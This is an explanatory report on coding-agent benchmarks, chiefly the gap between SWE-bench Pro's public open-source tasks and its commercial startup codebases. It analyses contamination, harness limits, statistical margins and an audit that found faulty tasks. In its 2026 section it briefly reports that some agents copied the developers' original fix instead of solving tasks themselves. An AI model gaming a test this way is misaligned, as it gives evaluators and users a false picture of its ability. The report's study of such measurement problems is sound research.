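# How well coding agents work on private and commercial codebases

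## How coding agents are tested, and what makes a codebase unseen

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it submits a change. Companies use coding agents to fix bugs and add features in their own software, but most published scores come from tests on open-source projects, which anyone can download to repeat the tests. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. Language models train on large amounts of public code, so a model may have seen those projects, and even the fixes, before the test. Researchers call this contamination. Epoch AI, a research institute that evaluates AI models, cites this risk as a reason to doubt that SWE-bench Verified scores carry over to closed-source code.

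A private codebase is code that a company has never published. Nearly every step in building a test can change an agent's score, so it is hard to establish whether agents do worse on private code, by how much, and why.

### One task from start to finish

Open Library is an Internet Archive project that aims to give every published book a web page. Its import software filled in missing book data from Amazon and ISBNdb, and its developers later added Google Books as a fallback. That change became a task in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) prints the task in full.

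The builders make each task from two consecutive commits, or saved states of the repository. The agent starts from the older commit. The builders separate the changes between the two commits into changes to the tests and all other changes, and use the latter as the reference solution. The agent gets neither the test changes nor the reference solution.

The agent does get a task description, which usually takes human work to prepare. One original commit message in the benchmark reads only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The benchmark's builders turned that into a bug report with steps to reproduce the fault. They also write a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on particular names, an interface. One requirement for Open Library is that the code log a warning and skip the record if Google Books returns more than one match for an ISBN. The interface lists functions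 such as `stage_from_google_books` and the file that must contain them.

The agent then works in a container, a sealed copy of the project that includes everything needed to run it. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, a prompt and limits on turns and cost. Deng and colleagues allowed 50 turns and used a harness called SWE-agent, which lets the model run shell commands, search directories, view files, replace passages of text and submit its work. On the Open Library task, an agent might search for the existing Amazon lookup, read the code around it, write the new functions, test them and submit.

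The hidden tests run only after the agent has finished its change. Some fail on the starting commit and must pass after the change, which shows that the new feature works. Others pass on the starting commit and must still pass afterwards, which shows that the agent broke nothing they cover. A task counts as resolved only if the change passes all the hidden tests, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. With one attempt per task, this equals pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Some benchmarks instead report pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in three attempts. Extra attempts can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so a pass@3 score from one benchmark is not directly comparable to a pass@1 score from another.

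### What a model may have seen

Training data can contain the repository, the discussion of the task, or the solution, and each helps in its own way.

A model familiar with a repository has learned its file layout, its naming habits and what each module does. This is real knowledge, like that of a developer who has worked on the project for years, but it doesn't help on a codebase the model hasn't seen. The discussion (the issue, its comments and the review of the proposed change) may explain the cause of a bug or point to the right file. An agent that can reproduce the solution, which is the merged change itself, doesn't need to solve the problem. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) grades recall similarly, from file and symbol names to the logic of the repair to the text of the patch or tests.

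Researchers can partly separate memory of particular tasks from familiarity with particular repositories. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models an issue and the project's name, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed fixing. They compared results on SWE-bench Verified with results on newer issues from the same projects and on issues from other popular projects. A drop in accuracy on the newer issues suggests memory of particular tasks, and a further drop on the other projects suggests familiarity with particular repositories. They found both drops, though the first could also occur because the newer issues are harder.

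An answer can also reach the agent during the test. Jarmak (2026), in the monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes this "solution leakage" from contamination. If a maintainer's comment in the task description spells out the fix, the agent can copy it, and that happens as easily with a company's internal ticket as with a public issue.

### Copyleft, recent tasks and private code

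A licence is the weakest protection. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release the source on the same terms. Deng and colleagues drew SWE-bench Pro's public and held-out sets from copyleft projects, and bought startup code for a third, commercial set. They reason that the copyleft licence creates a legal barrier to commercial training. It may do so, but the copyleft code is still on the open web.

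*AgentSeal*, an audit by the makers of a contamination-checking tool, found text from the reference solutions to 234 of the 731 public tasks (32%) in other public repositories. The audit gives no dates for these copies, some of which may come from other people's evaluation pipelines, and it does not claim that any model trained on them. Its figures also need some care, since it counts 76 source repositories in a set that Deng and colleagues drew from 11. Even without such copies, the solution to a public task is in the project's own public history from the day the developers merge it.

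Recent tasks do better, because nobody can train on a fix that does not exist yet. Jarmak writes the rule as a condition on a task *t* and a model *m* together:

eligible(*t*, *m*) if and only if first_public_at(*t*) > training_cutoff(*m*)

The rule depends on two dates, and either can be misleading. People may discuss a bug in a public chat before anyone files it, and a developer's stated cutoff may leave out later rounds of fine-tuning. Tasks also don't stay unseen, since the next model can train on this month's tasks. And the rule covers only the discussion and the solution, not the rest of the repository. If someone reports a bug today in a ten-year-old public project, models have had years to train on the surrounding code.

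Private code is the strongest of these protections because it can remove all three kinds of exposure, but only if it has stayed private.

### Private code is for sale

Private code often does not stay with the company that wrote it. Scale AI bought repositories from startups to build SWE-bench Pro's commercial set, which is used for evaluation. Companies also buy code for training. 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI* reproduces an email in which Google offers to pay app developers for live codebases and abandoned prototypes. The licence is non-exclusive, so developers may sell the same code elsewhere. In the email, Google lists "developing coding evals and benchmarks" among the uses it has found for such code, and links to a page about partnerships to improve its AI products.

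Failed startups are another source. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds companies down, licenses out their source code and internal messages. In *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, Jacobs cites a Forbes report of nearly 100 such deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. The count has since passed 150, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (2026), which also describes a founder who got about $25,000 for his codebase. Buyers in this market price code by how many useful training tasks they expect to get from it. In *Would you license your old/dead codebase as AI training data for $10k?*, Hansel_hud_gtm_guy, an employee of the broker HUD AI, tells founders that several buyers can license the same code.

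In IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*, Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which builds training environments, says a group offered him a large company's codebase for millions of dollars. He concluded that the group had no right to sell it.

The trade is real but poorly documented. Google's email is a primary document, but the deal counts and prices come mostly from brokers with something to sell, often through second-hand reports. None of these accounts ties a named codebase to a named model, and nobody outside the labs can say what share of private code has ended up in training data. For a benchmark, it therefore makes sense to ask who has held copies of the code and on what terms. An exclusive purchase from a startup gives more assurance that the code is unseen than a licence that the startup could also have granted to an AI lab.

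Private code can also resemble a model's training data even if no one has sold it. *Protect Your Code Against Licensing Risks*, in Communications of the ACM, warns that programs written with generative AI tools may include open-source code. A private fork of a public project is an extreme case, because a model may have been trained on most of its files even though that exact repository was never published. "Unseen" is therefore a matter of degree. An ordinary online shop built on a popular framework is less unseen than a trading system written in a bank's own programming language.

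### The public-private gap

The public-private gap is a model's resolve rate on public repositories (P) minus its rate on private ones (V), in percentage points. It can also stand as a share of the public score:

gap in points = P − V

gap as a share = (P − V) / P

A drop measured in percentage points can give a very different impression from the same drop measured as a share of the public score. An agent that falls from 60% to 50% and one that falls from 15% to 5% both lose ten points, but the first loses a sixth of its successes and the second loses two thirds. Shares are unstable when the public score is low, because a difference of a few points then changes them a lot.

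When a private test set is small, its score and the gap from the public score are both uncertain. Suppose an agent resolves 40% of 700 public tasks and 30% of 100 private ones. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval around the ten-point gap runs from roughly zero to 20 points. Real tasks are not independent, because many come from the same repository and repositories differ a lot. In SWE-bench Pro's public set, every model scores below 10% on some repositories, while some models score above 50% on others. The score on a private set from a handful of companies could therefore be high or low depending on which companies took part.

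Even if the gap is reliable, it reflects many factors besides exposure, and exposure itself includes more than training data. Jarmak points out that developers adapt an agent to a public benchmark, without changing the model's weights, when they keep each harness change that raises its score and drop each one that lowers it.

Differences in task difficulty could also explain the gap between public and private results. Deng and colleagues found that resolve rates drop sharply as a fix involves more files, so a private set with larger changes would produce lower scores than a public one even if no model had trained on either. Most models in their tests also did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript, where results ranged from near zero to over 30%.

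The wording of the task can matter more than either. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interface and left only the problem statement, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2% on the same public set. Part of that fall comes from grading, because the tests require particular names and behaviour, and an agent that has to guess them can write a sound change and still fail. Tests can also pass changes that are wrong. Jarmak cites work by Yu and colleagues (2026), who wrote plausible but wrong patches and then added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the changes that had passed before, and the top score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The gap between public and private scores therefore also depends on how strict each set's tests are.

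The harness also affects scores. In one SWE-bench Pro analysis, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, 73% of GPT-5's failed runs ended before the agent had submitted anything. An automated judge attributed nearly all of those to misuse of tools. Such failures reflect the fit between model and harness as much as the code, so a gap between scores from two different harnesses means very little. A fair comparison keeps the model, harness, limits and kind of task the same and changes only the origin of the code.

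### Private mirrors and retroactive twins

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) compares two Claude models' results on sets of tasks that do not match. The models had to name the files a fix would change, given only the issue text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named all of them for 65% of SWE-bench Verified issues and 12% of issues from BeetleBox, another set of public projects. Memory could explain the difference, but BeetleBox fixes may also touch more files. That would fit the smaller difference, 30 points instead of 53, when naming one correct file is enough. As Jarmak notes, nobody established that the issues were equally hard.

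Jarmak proposes a matched control, a set of unexposed tasks that resembles the public set in language, repository size, issue format, expected patch size, dependencies and how much the agent must search before editing. The same model attempts both sets several times under the same conditions, and the difference between its results estimates the effect of exposure for that model only.

One way to get such a set is to build a private mirror by repeating the public benchmark's collection procedure on new material and never releasing the result. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a school arithmetic benchmark, and Jarmak reports drops of up to eight points, with little or no drop for many of the leading models. Mirrors for coding take a lot of work to build because every task needs a working environment and sound tests, and they become less useful as copies spread or developers tune against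 them. SWE-bench Pro's held-out set has 858 tasks that mirror the public ones but use code from other copyleft projects. It can reveal overfitting to the published tasks, but it cannot show how well an agent works on code that was never public.

A retroactive twin set is a set of new tasks built to match the measured properties of an old benchmark. It works only for models whose training ended before the twins came out. Haimes and colleagues (2024) built one for a question-answering benchmark and required it to pass four statistical tests of whether it was indistinguishable from the original. According to Jarmak, some of the 20 models still scored up to 16 points higher on the public version.

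A gap that remains after matching may well be the effect of exposure, which the design is meant to detect, but it may also come from a difference nobody measured. The checks compare only recorded features, and two tasks with equal patch sizes can differ in how much unwritten knowledge they require. Jarmak therefore warns against using the 16 points as a correction for coding scores.

A company's codebase may be hard for agents because it relies on in-house libraries that appear nowhere else. A study that strictly matches private tasks to public ones would either drop the tasks that use these libraries, because they have no public counterpart, or pair them with public tasks whose dependencies are equally obscure. Either choice gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of exposure, but it also removes part of the performance drop that the company would see in practice.

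## SWE-bench Pro's commercial set: the 2025 comparison

In September 2025 Scale AI published scores for the same models, in the same harness, on open-source projects and on codebases it had acquired from startups. Every model did worse on the startup code. The drops ranged from one to ten percentage points, which can be a large share of the score, since no model scored above 26% on the open-source projects.

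The comparison holds the model and the harness fixed, but the revised version of Deng and colleagues' paper makes the gap easy to overstate. It lists the commercial scores beside public scores from what look like more generous runs, and subtracting one from the other gives a gap two and a half to four times too large. Even the correct gap is uncertain and has several possible causes. The scores are also specific to the models of 2025. OpenAI, which has since audited the public tasks for faults, reports that the best public result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

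### Three sets from 41 repositories

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 copyleft projects, and anyone can download it. The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other copyleft projects, and Scale keeps it private. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 startup codebases. Scale keeps that code private too, but publishes the scores.

It is not entirely clear how Scale got the startup code. In the paper, Deng and colleagues write that they contacted companies and purchased their repositories, but also mention formal partnership agreements with early-stage startups. In the launch post, they say the same code came from "Scale's internal assets". They don't mention exclusivity in any of these descriptions, so the startups may have been free to license the code to others. That probably matters little for the 2025 scores, since the trade in dead startups'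 code was new, but it matters more for each later model.

All three sets were built by the same process, according to the paper. The builders kept only pairs of commits from each project's history whose new tests fail on the older commit and pass on the newer one. Software engineers then built a container for each project by hand, working through its packages, build tools and documentation until the code and its tests ran. To catch flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on identical code, the builders ran the tests several times against the reference solution and dropped any task that did not pass every time. Finally, people read the tests that an agent's change would have to turn from failing to passing. They removed tests that were unrelated to the task description or covered too much, and dropped the task if no tests were left.

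The builders also wanted the tasks to be hard, so they excluded any that needed changes of ten lines or fewer. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. By comparison, 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines.

People wrote the task descriptions from the original developers' commits, issues and pull requests. They also wrote a list of requirements, which states what the software must do and leaves the agent to decide how. They wrote this list with the tests in view, so if a test checks for a particular error message in the log, a requirement gives that message word for word. One requirement for the Open Library task gives the exact URL from which the program must fetch book data, including its two query parameters, because no agent could have worked that out from the code.

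It is hard to tell how well this account fits the commercial set. Deng and colleagues write that each repository contributes between 50 and 100 tasks, so that no model gains much from being good at one project. The public set, with an average of 66 tasks per repository, and the held-out set, with about 72, fit this rule. But the commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases, or about 15 per codebase, so the rule cannot have applied there. The published charts of patch size, file count and task type also cover only the public set. There is no published breakdown of the commercial set by language, patch size or repository size, which would be the most useful information for interpreting differences in scores.

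### The scores at matching limits

Deng and colleagues ran all the models in SWE-agent with its default prompt. They had also tried Agentless, another popular harness, but it had trouble editing several files at once and scored low. The public scores in the table below come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task, and the commercial runs very probably had the same limits. "High" and "medium" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons before it acts. The margins are 95% intervals for the drop, calculated from the scores and the numbers of tasks.

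| Model | Public set (731 tasks) | Commercial set (276 tasks) | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 ± 5.3 | 39% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 ± 5.2 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 | 48% |
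| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 | 27% |

The differences are small when counted in tasks. Sonnet 4 resolved 25 of the 276 commercial tasks and would have resolved about 49 at its rate on the public set. Opus 4.1 resolved 49, which is 14 fewer than the 63 expected from its public rate.

The order of the models changes as well. GPT-5 (high) leads Opus 4.1 by about three points on the public set and trails it by two on the commercial set. Opus 4.1's success rate falls by about a fifth from the public set to the commercial set, while Sonnet 4's falls by almost half. Both are Anthropic models, so they were presumably trained on much the same public code. If so, memory of that code doesn't easily explain such a large difference between them, though the margins of error are wide enough that chance could account for a good part of it.

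### Sonnet 4 at 42.7%

In the revised paper's main table for the public set, Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% and GPT-5 (high) scores 41.8%. In the table for the commercial set, they score 9.1% and 15.7%, which is 33.6 and 26.1 points lower. Sonnet 4 seems to lose nearly four fifths of its success rate when the code is private.

Most of that difference appears on the public tasks alone. A table at the back of the paper gives the public results under the limit of 50 turns and $2, where Sonnet 4 scores 17.6%. That is 25.1 points below its other run on the same 731 tasks, which accounts for three quarters of its apparent gap. For GPT-5 (high), the two public runs differ by 15.9 points, out of an apparent gap of 26.1. This leaves 8.5 points for Sonnet 4 and 10.2 for GPT-5 to attribute to the move from public to commercial code.

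The two public scores seem to differ because the newer runs had looser limits. The project page lists Sonnet 4 at the same 42.70%, from runs with up to 250 turns and no cost cap. The paper's methods section gives a maximum of 50 turns for all models, but its analysis section and the caption of the table at the back treat the runs limited to 50 turns and $2 as separate. This implies that the main public results came from other runs, but neither passage gives the limits of those runs. The conclusion still puts the top models at 23%, which fits the older, capped runs and contradicts the new public table.

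The commercial table doesn't list the limits used for its runs, but they were probably 50 turns and a $2 cost cap. In a note dated 3 October on the benchmark's code page, Deng and colleagues explain that they used those limits for the research paper's results, that the limits held the models back, and that they were now running further tests with 250 turns and no cost cap. The commercial scores of 17.8% for Opus 4.1 and 14.9% for GPT-5 were already in the launch post of 19 September, so they predate the looser runs. The abstract still on the project page, evidently the paper's first, also has GPT-5 in the lead at 23.3%, which is its score on the public set with the capped limits. The commercial ranking also fits the capped runs better, because GPT-5 is well ahead of Sonnet 4 on both the commercial set and the capped public set but slightly behind it with looser limits.

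The GPT-5 (high) row shows the largest drop in the table, but its run conditions are the least certain. The launch post gives only the 14.9%, which the revised paper assigns to the medium setting, so the 15.7% may come from a later run. The 15.7% also doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 276 (43 would be 15.6% and 44 would be 15.9%), so perhaps a task or two was left out of the count. If the run allowed 250 turns, it should be compared with the public score of 41.8%, and the gap would be 26 points. A 250-turn limit seems unlikely, though, because the looser limits helped GPT-5 a lot on the public tasks and this score is close to the medium one.

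Deng and colleagues repeat the mismatched comparison in a lay summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, where they put the top results at under 45% on the public set and under 20% on the startup code. Both statements are true, but the first is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6% and the second on Opus 4.1 at 17.8%, so the results differ in model and almost certainly in turn limit, as well as in the origin of the code. Only Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 (high) appear in both of the paper's main tables.

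The reported results of the looser runs are also inconsistent. GPT-5 (high) scores 36.3% on the project page, where Deng and colleagues call the results initial and subject to change, but 41.8% in the revised paper and 41.78% on the public leaderboard. This 5.5-point difference, for the same model on the same tasks, is larger than the public-private gap for Opus 4.1. One of the paper's tables lists 16.2% as the score of the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and another lists it as the score of the 20-billion version. One of the tables is presumably wrong.

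The comparison has no commercial score for Sonnet 4 with 250 turns, and the scores with a 50-turn limit don't show whether the higher limit would widen or narrow the gap between public and commercial results. If the ratio of its commercial score to its public score stayed the same as in the 50-turn runs, Sonnet 4 would score about 22% on the commercial set against 42.7% on the public set. The gap would grow from 8.5 points to about 20, even though the model's relative performance on private code hadn't changed. But an agent may need more turns to find its way around an unfamiliar codebase. In that case, the 50-turn limit would lower its score more on the startup code than on the public projects, and raising the limit would close part of the gap.

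### How much of the drop could be chance

Scale AI gives a margin of about three points either way for the leading capped public scores, for example 22.71 ± 3.04 for Opus 4.1. The commercial set is much smaller, so its margins are wider. The margin for the difference combines the two. With P for the public score and V for the commercial one, both as fractions:

margin = 1.96 × √( P(1 − P)/731 + V(1 − V)/276 )

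For Opus 4.1, this gives a margin of 5.4 points, so its measured drop of 4.9 could reflect anything from a loss of about ten points to a gain of half a point. For GPT-5 (high), the drop is 10.2 ± 5.3 points, or between 4.9 and 15.5. By this calculation, the drops for both GPT-5 settings and Sonnet 4 are larger than chance would explain, but those for Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are not. More public tasks would barely narrow the margin. Even if Scale had tested Opus 4.1 on a million of them, the 276 commercial tasks alone would leave a margin of 4.5 points.

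This analysis treats the tasks as independent, but tasks from the same repository are not. Conclusions about company code in general, rather than these particular startups, rest on a sample of 18 commercial codebases compared with 11 public projects.

Suppose a model's success rate varies from repository to repository with a standard deviation of ten points. The choice of repositories would then add its own error to the gap:

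1.96 × √( 10²/11 + 10²/18 ) ≈ 7.5 points

If success rates vary between codebases with a standard deviation of ten points, the margin of error for GPT-5 (high), including the error from the tasks, is about nine points, so its drop of 10.2 points is only just distinguishable from zero. With a standard deviation of twelve points, it is not. Deng and colleagues have published no success rates by codebase for the commercial set, so the true spread is unknown, but ten points seems plausible given how widely scores vary between the public repositories.

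All six models scored lower on the commercial set, which is decent evidence that its tasks were harder for the agents of 2025. The agreement between models adds very little evidence on whether another 18 startups would have given the same result, because every model faced the same 276 tasks. If Scale happened to buy from startups with difficult code, every model's score would drop.

### Unfamiliar code or harder code

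Scale interprets the drop as a failure to generalise. In the launch post, Deng and colleagues call it a critical finding and say it shows that current models are less capable of solving novel problems in commercial codebases. Scale Labs calls the set "the ultimate test of generalization" on its page for the commercial results, *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)*.

If models do worse on code that cannot have been in their training data, some of their success on public code may come from having trained on it. This inference is reasonable because the public projects have been on the open web for years, a copyleft licence does not guarantee that model developers leave code out of training, and the startup code was never published.

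But Scale also maintains that the public set is clean. In the same post, Deng and colleagues describe the copyleft projects and the startup code together as "code that models haven't been trained on". Memory of the public projects can explain the gap only if the copyleft licenses failed to keep those projects out of the training data. They may well have failed, but then the public set is not the contamination-resistant benchmark that Scale set out to build.

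In the paper itself, Deng and colleagues instead write that the gap highlights the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases. But a codebase that is hard to navigate because it is large, poorly documented or full of unwritten conventions would be just as hard if it were public. "Enterprise" is also a loose description of code from early-stage startups. Results on such code may carry over poorly to a bank's twenty-year-old payment system, which could be much harder for an agent, or at least hard in different ways.

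The lower commercial scores could instead come from differences between the commercial and public tasks that are unrelated to exposure. Programming language is an obvious candidate, since most models in the benchmark do better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript. Suppose a model with no memory of any of the tasks resolves 30% of those in Go and Python and 15% of those in JavaScript and TypeScript. It would score 22.5% on a public set split evenly between the two groups, but about 17% on a commercial set with 85% of its tasks in JavaScript and TypeScript. That drop is close to Opus 4.1's. Startups do write a lot of web software in JavaScript and TypeScript, but the commercial set's language mix is unpublished, so nobody outside Scale can repeat this calculation with the real figures.

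*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) groups possible sources of difficulty into properties of the required patch, the repository and the issue description, and studies them across 51,000 tasks. According to its review of earlier work, no existing benchmark, including SWE-bench Pro, explains why some tasks are harder than others. Adjusting the public-private gap for difficulty would require data on these properties for both sets, but the data are not available for the commercial set.

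Scores can differ greatly between kinds of task. Top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified and around 23% on the public set of SWE-bench Pro, although both sets consist of open-source code. Some of that fall of almost 50 points comes from different harnesses and limits, and some may come from memory of the older, more famous benchmark, but Deng and colleagues give much weight to the longer, harder tasks as an explanation. A fairly small difference in difficulty could therefore cause a drop of five or ten points between a public set and a commercial one.

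Scale could use its held-out set to help test whether the choice of repositories explains the drop on the startup code. Like the public set, the held-out set comes from copyleft projects, but different ones. If a model scored five points lower on the held-out set than on the public set, that would show that changing repositories can move a score by five points even when the new code is just as public. The drop on the startup code would then look much less remarkable. If the two copyleft sets gave nearly equal scores, the commercial drop would be harder to attribute to chance in which repositories were chosen. Scale has said that it will not publish held-out results on its leaderboards, and keeps the set for future analysis.

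### Failures that nobody has examined

One way to choose between these explanations would be to read the failed commercial runs, which could show whether an agent failed to find the right file or found it and misused an in-house library. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the last 20 turns of each failed run in the public set and had it pick one cause from a fixed list. They did not do this for the commercial set, to avoid leaking its code, so the causes of failure in the startups' repositories are unknown.

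In the public analysis, the share of failed runs that ended before the agent had submitted anything was 26% for Opus 4.1, 28% for GPT-4o, 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56% for Sonnet 4 and 73% for GPT-5 (high). Sonnet 4 mostly ran out of context or repeated the same steps. Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which had the highest shares, also lost the largest part of their public score on the commercial set. The turn and cost limits may have contributed to these drops, since agents that already struggled to finish would run out of turns more often if the startup code took longer to explore.

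Five models are too few to support a firm conclusion, though, and the counts behind these percentages have problems. GPT-4o has 789 failed runs on a set of 731 tasks. Opus 4.1 has 689, but its resolve rate of 22.7% implies at most 565. The counts for GPT-5 fit its score. For some of the other models, the analysis must draw on runs other than those in the results table.

### What the requirements are worth

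Removing the written requirements and the interface lowers the scores of GPT-5 (high) and Opus 4.1 more than moving from public to commercial code does. On the public set, GPT-5 loses 17.5 points without them and Opus 4.1 loses 14.5, which leaves both just above 8% and nearly eliminates GPT-5's lead. Moving to the commercial set's startup code lowers their scores by 10.2 and 4.9 points, respectively.

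Deng and colleagues attribute the fall in scores to tests that reject sound solutions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their goal of designing tasks that agents could solve from the problem statement alone. Grading probably explains only part of the fall, and some agents in the stripped-down condition probably build the wrong thing because nobody told them what was wanted. The published scores do not separate the two causes.

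A modest difference in the quality of the task descriptions could look like an effect of private code. If the commercial requirements gave Opus 4.1 only two thirds of the help that the public ones do, that alone would account for its drop. Whoever wrote the requirements for the startup tasks may have had less information to work from. Established open-source projects leave long public discussions in which users and maintainers explain what they want, while a small startup may settle the same questions in conversation. Deng and colleagues report that every task received the same human treatment, but they ran the test without requirements only on the public set, so they did not measure how much the requirements help on startup code.

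Agents in the comparison had the exact log messages or function names that the tests check for, on both the public and commercial sets. A company's developers rarely write these details in their tickets, which is a further reason for the company to look at the lower figures when estimating how an agent will do on its own work.

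## SWE-bench Pro in 2026: newer models and faults in the public tasks

Scale AI kept testing newer models on both sets after the 2025 paper, and the best score on the startup code rose from 17.8% to 51.5% in about a year. Every model still scored lower on the startup code than on the public projects, by 5 to 16 percentage points for the four models that ran in the same harness on both sets.

During the same year, researchers found that about a third of the public tasks had faulty tests or descriptions, and that some agents had copied the developers' fix instead of writing their own. Scale has since repaired the public set, and the best models now resolve nearly all of its tasks. Scale has not published a repaired commercial set or scores on one.

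### Four models in the same harness

Morph, which sells tools and models for coding agents, copied both of Scale's leaderboards in September 2026. Its commercial figures are second-hand, but the copy seems accurate because the public scores match Scale's own table and the older commercial scores match those Scale published in 2025.

Scale puts an asterisk on models that ran in mini-swe-agent, a simpler harness that gives the model only a command line. The other models ran in the earlier SWE-agent harness. In the public table from Deng and colleagues, five models have the asterisk. Morph reports it for four of those five on the commercial board:

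| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.9 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 6.8 | 27% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 6.9 | 9% |

The margins are 95% intervals, calculated as for the 2025 scores. If the tasks are independent, all the drops except Opus 4.6's are larger than chance would explain. The public and commercial runs probably also had the same turn and cost limits. Scale had adopted 250 turns and no cost cap before any of these models came out, and it uses grey to mark public runs that had tighter limits. But Morph doesn't state the limits for the commercial runs.

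The fifth model with an asterisk on the public leaderboard is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 46.1% on the public set and 32.2% on the commercial set. According to Morph, the commercial run used the earlier harness, so the 13.9-point difference would not be a like-for-like comparison. Morph may be wrong about this, because it also reports only three of the leaderboard's five asterisks.

Two slightly older models have even larger drops. Gemini 3 Pro goes from 43.3% to 18.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.9% to 23.4%. None of these runs has an asterisk, so the harness may be the same on both sets, but the turn limit seems to have differed, at least for Opus 4.5. The next version, Opus 4.6, scored only six points higher on the public set but twice as high on the commercial set, at 47.1%. The Center for AI Safety ran both models on the public set in a single harness for *Evaluating AI Progress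 on SWE-Bench Pro* and also found a modest improvement, from 51.4% for Opus 4.5 to 56.7% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 could have become much better at unfamiliar code in particular, but more likely Opus 4.5's commercial run had the old limit of 50 turns. That limit also caused Sonnet 4's apparent loss of nearly four fifths of its score.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap hasn't narrowed in points. The drops were between 1.3 and 10.2 points in 2025 and between 4.8 and 15.7 points in 2026. As a share of the public score, they shrank from 22–48% to 9–27%.

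Much of that improvement comes from the choice of measure, because the same drop in points is a smaller share of a higher score. The gap widens when failure rates are compared instead. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, failed 14% more often on the commercial set than on the public set, and GPT-5.4 failed 38% more often.

The odds of success (successes divided by failures) give a fairer comparison between weak and strong models. For both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the odds were about 1.9 times as high on the public set as on the commercial set. The ratio was 1.4 for Opus 4.1 and 1.2 for Opus 4.6, a difference well within the margin of error. By this measure, newer models got much better on both sets, but the commercial set remained harder by about the same amount.

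Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because the harness changed along with the models. Scale moved from SWE-agent with 50 turns to mini-swe-agent with, most likely, 250, and has not published scores for any one model with both set-ups on both sets. The harness can also change the order of the models. GPT-5.4 is seven points ahead of Opus 4.6 on Scale's public board, but six points behind in CAIS's command-line harness, at 50.5% against 56.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

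### OpenAI's audit of the public tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of SWE-bench Pro that it had made in February. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks and concludes that about 30% are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and earlier attempts by models. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, agents built on Codex examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the repository, which helped them tell a real omission from a detail that a developer could work out from nearby code. A researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis and found 249 broken tasks,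 or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so any faults there would raise both figures.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests demand a particular implementation that the description doesn't mention.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out behaviour that the tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading descriptions contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour.
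- Low-coverage tests check too little of the change, so an incomplete fix can pass.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library. The task description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Three of these kinds of fault lower an agent's score, while low-coverage tests raise it. The two reviews differed most on low coverage. It was the most common label among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and among the reviewing agents for 4.1%.

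Agents can sometimes pass a broken task. If they failed every task with one of the other three faults, the best possible score would be about 75% to 77%, but OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3%, so some agents must have met requirements they were not given. They may have guessed correctly from the project's conventions, remembered the original code, or copied it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about memory. It puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24% and criticizes some tests for requiring class names exactly as the maintainers wrote them.

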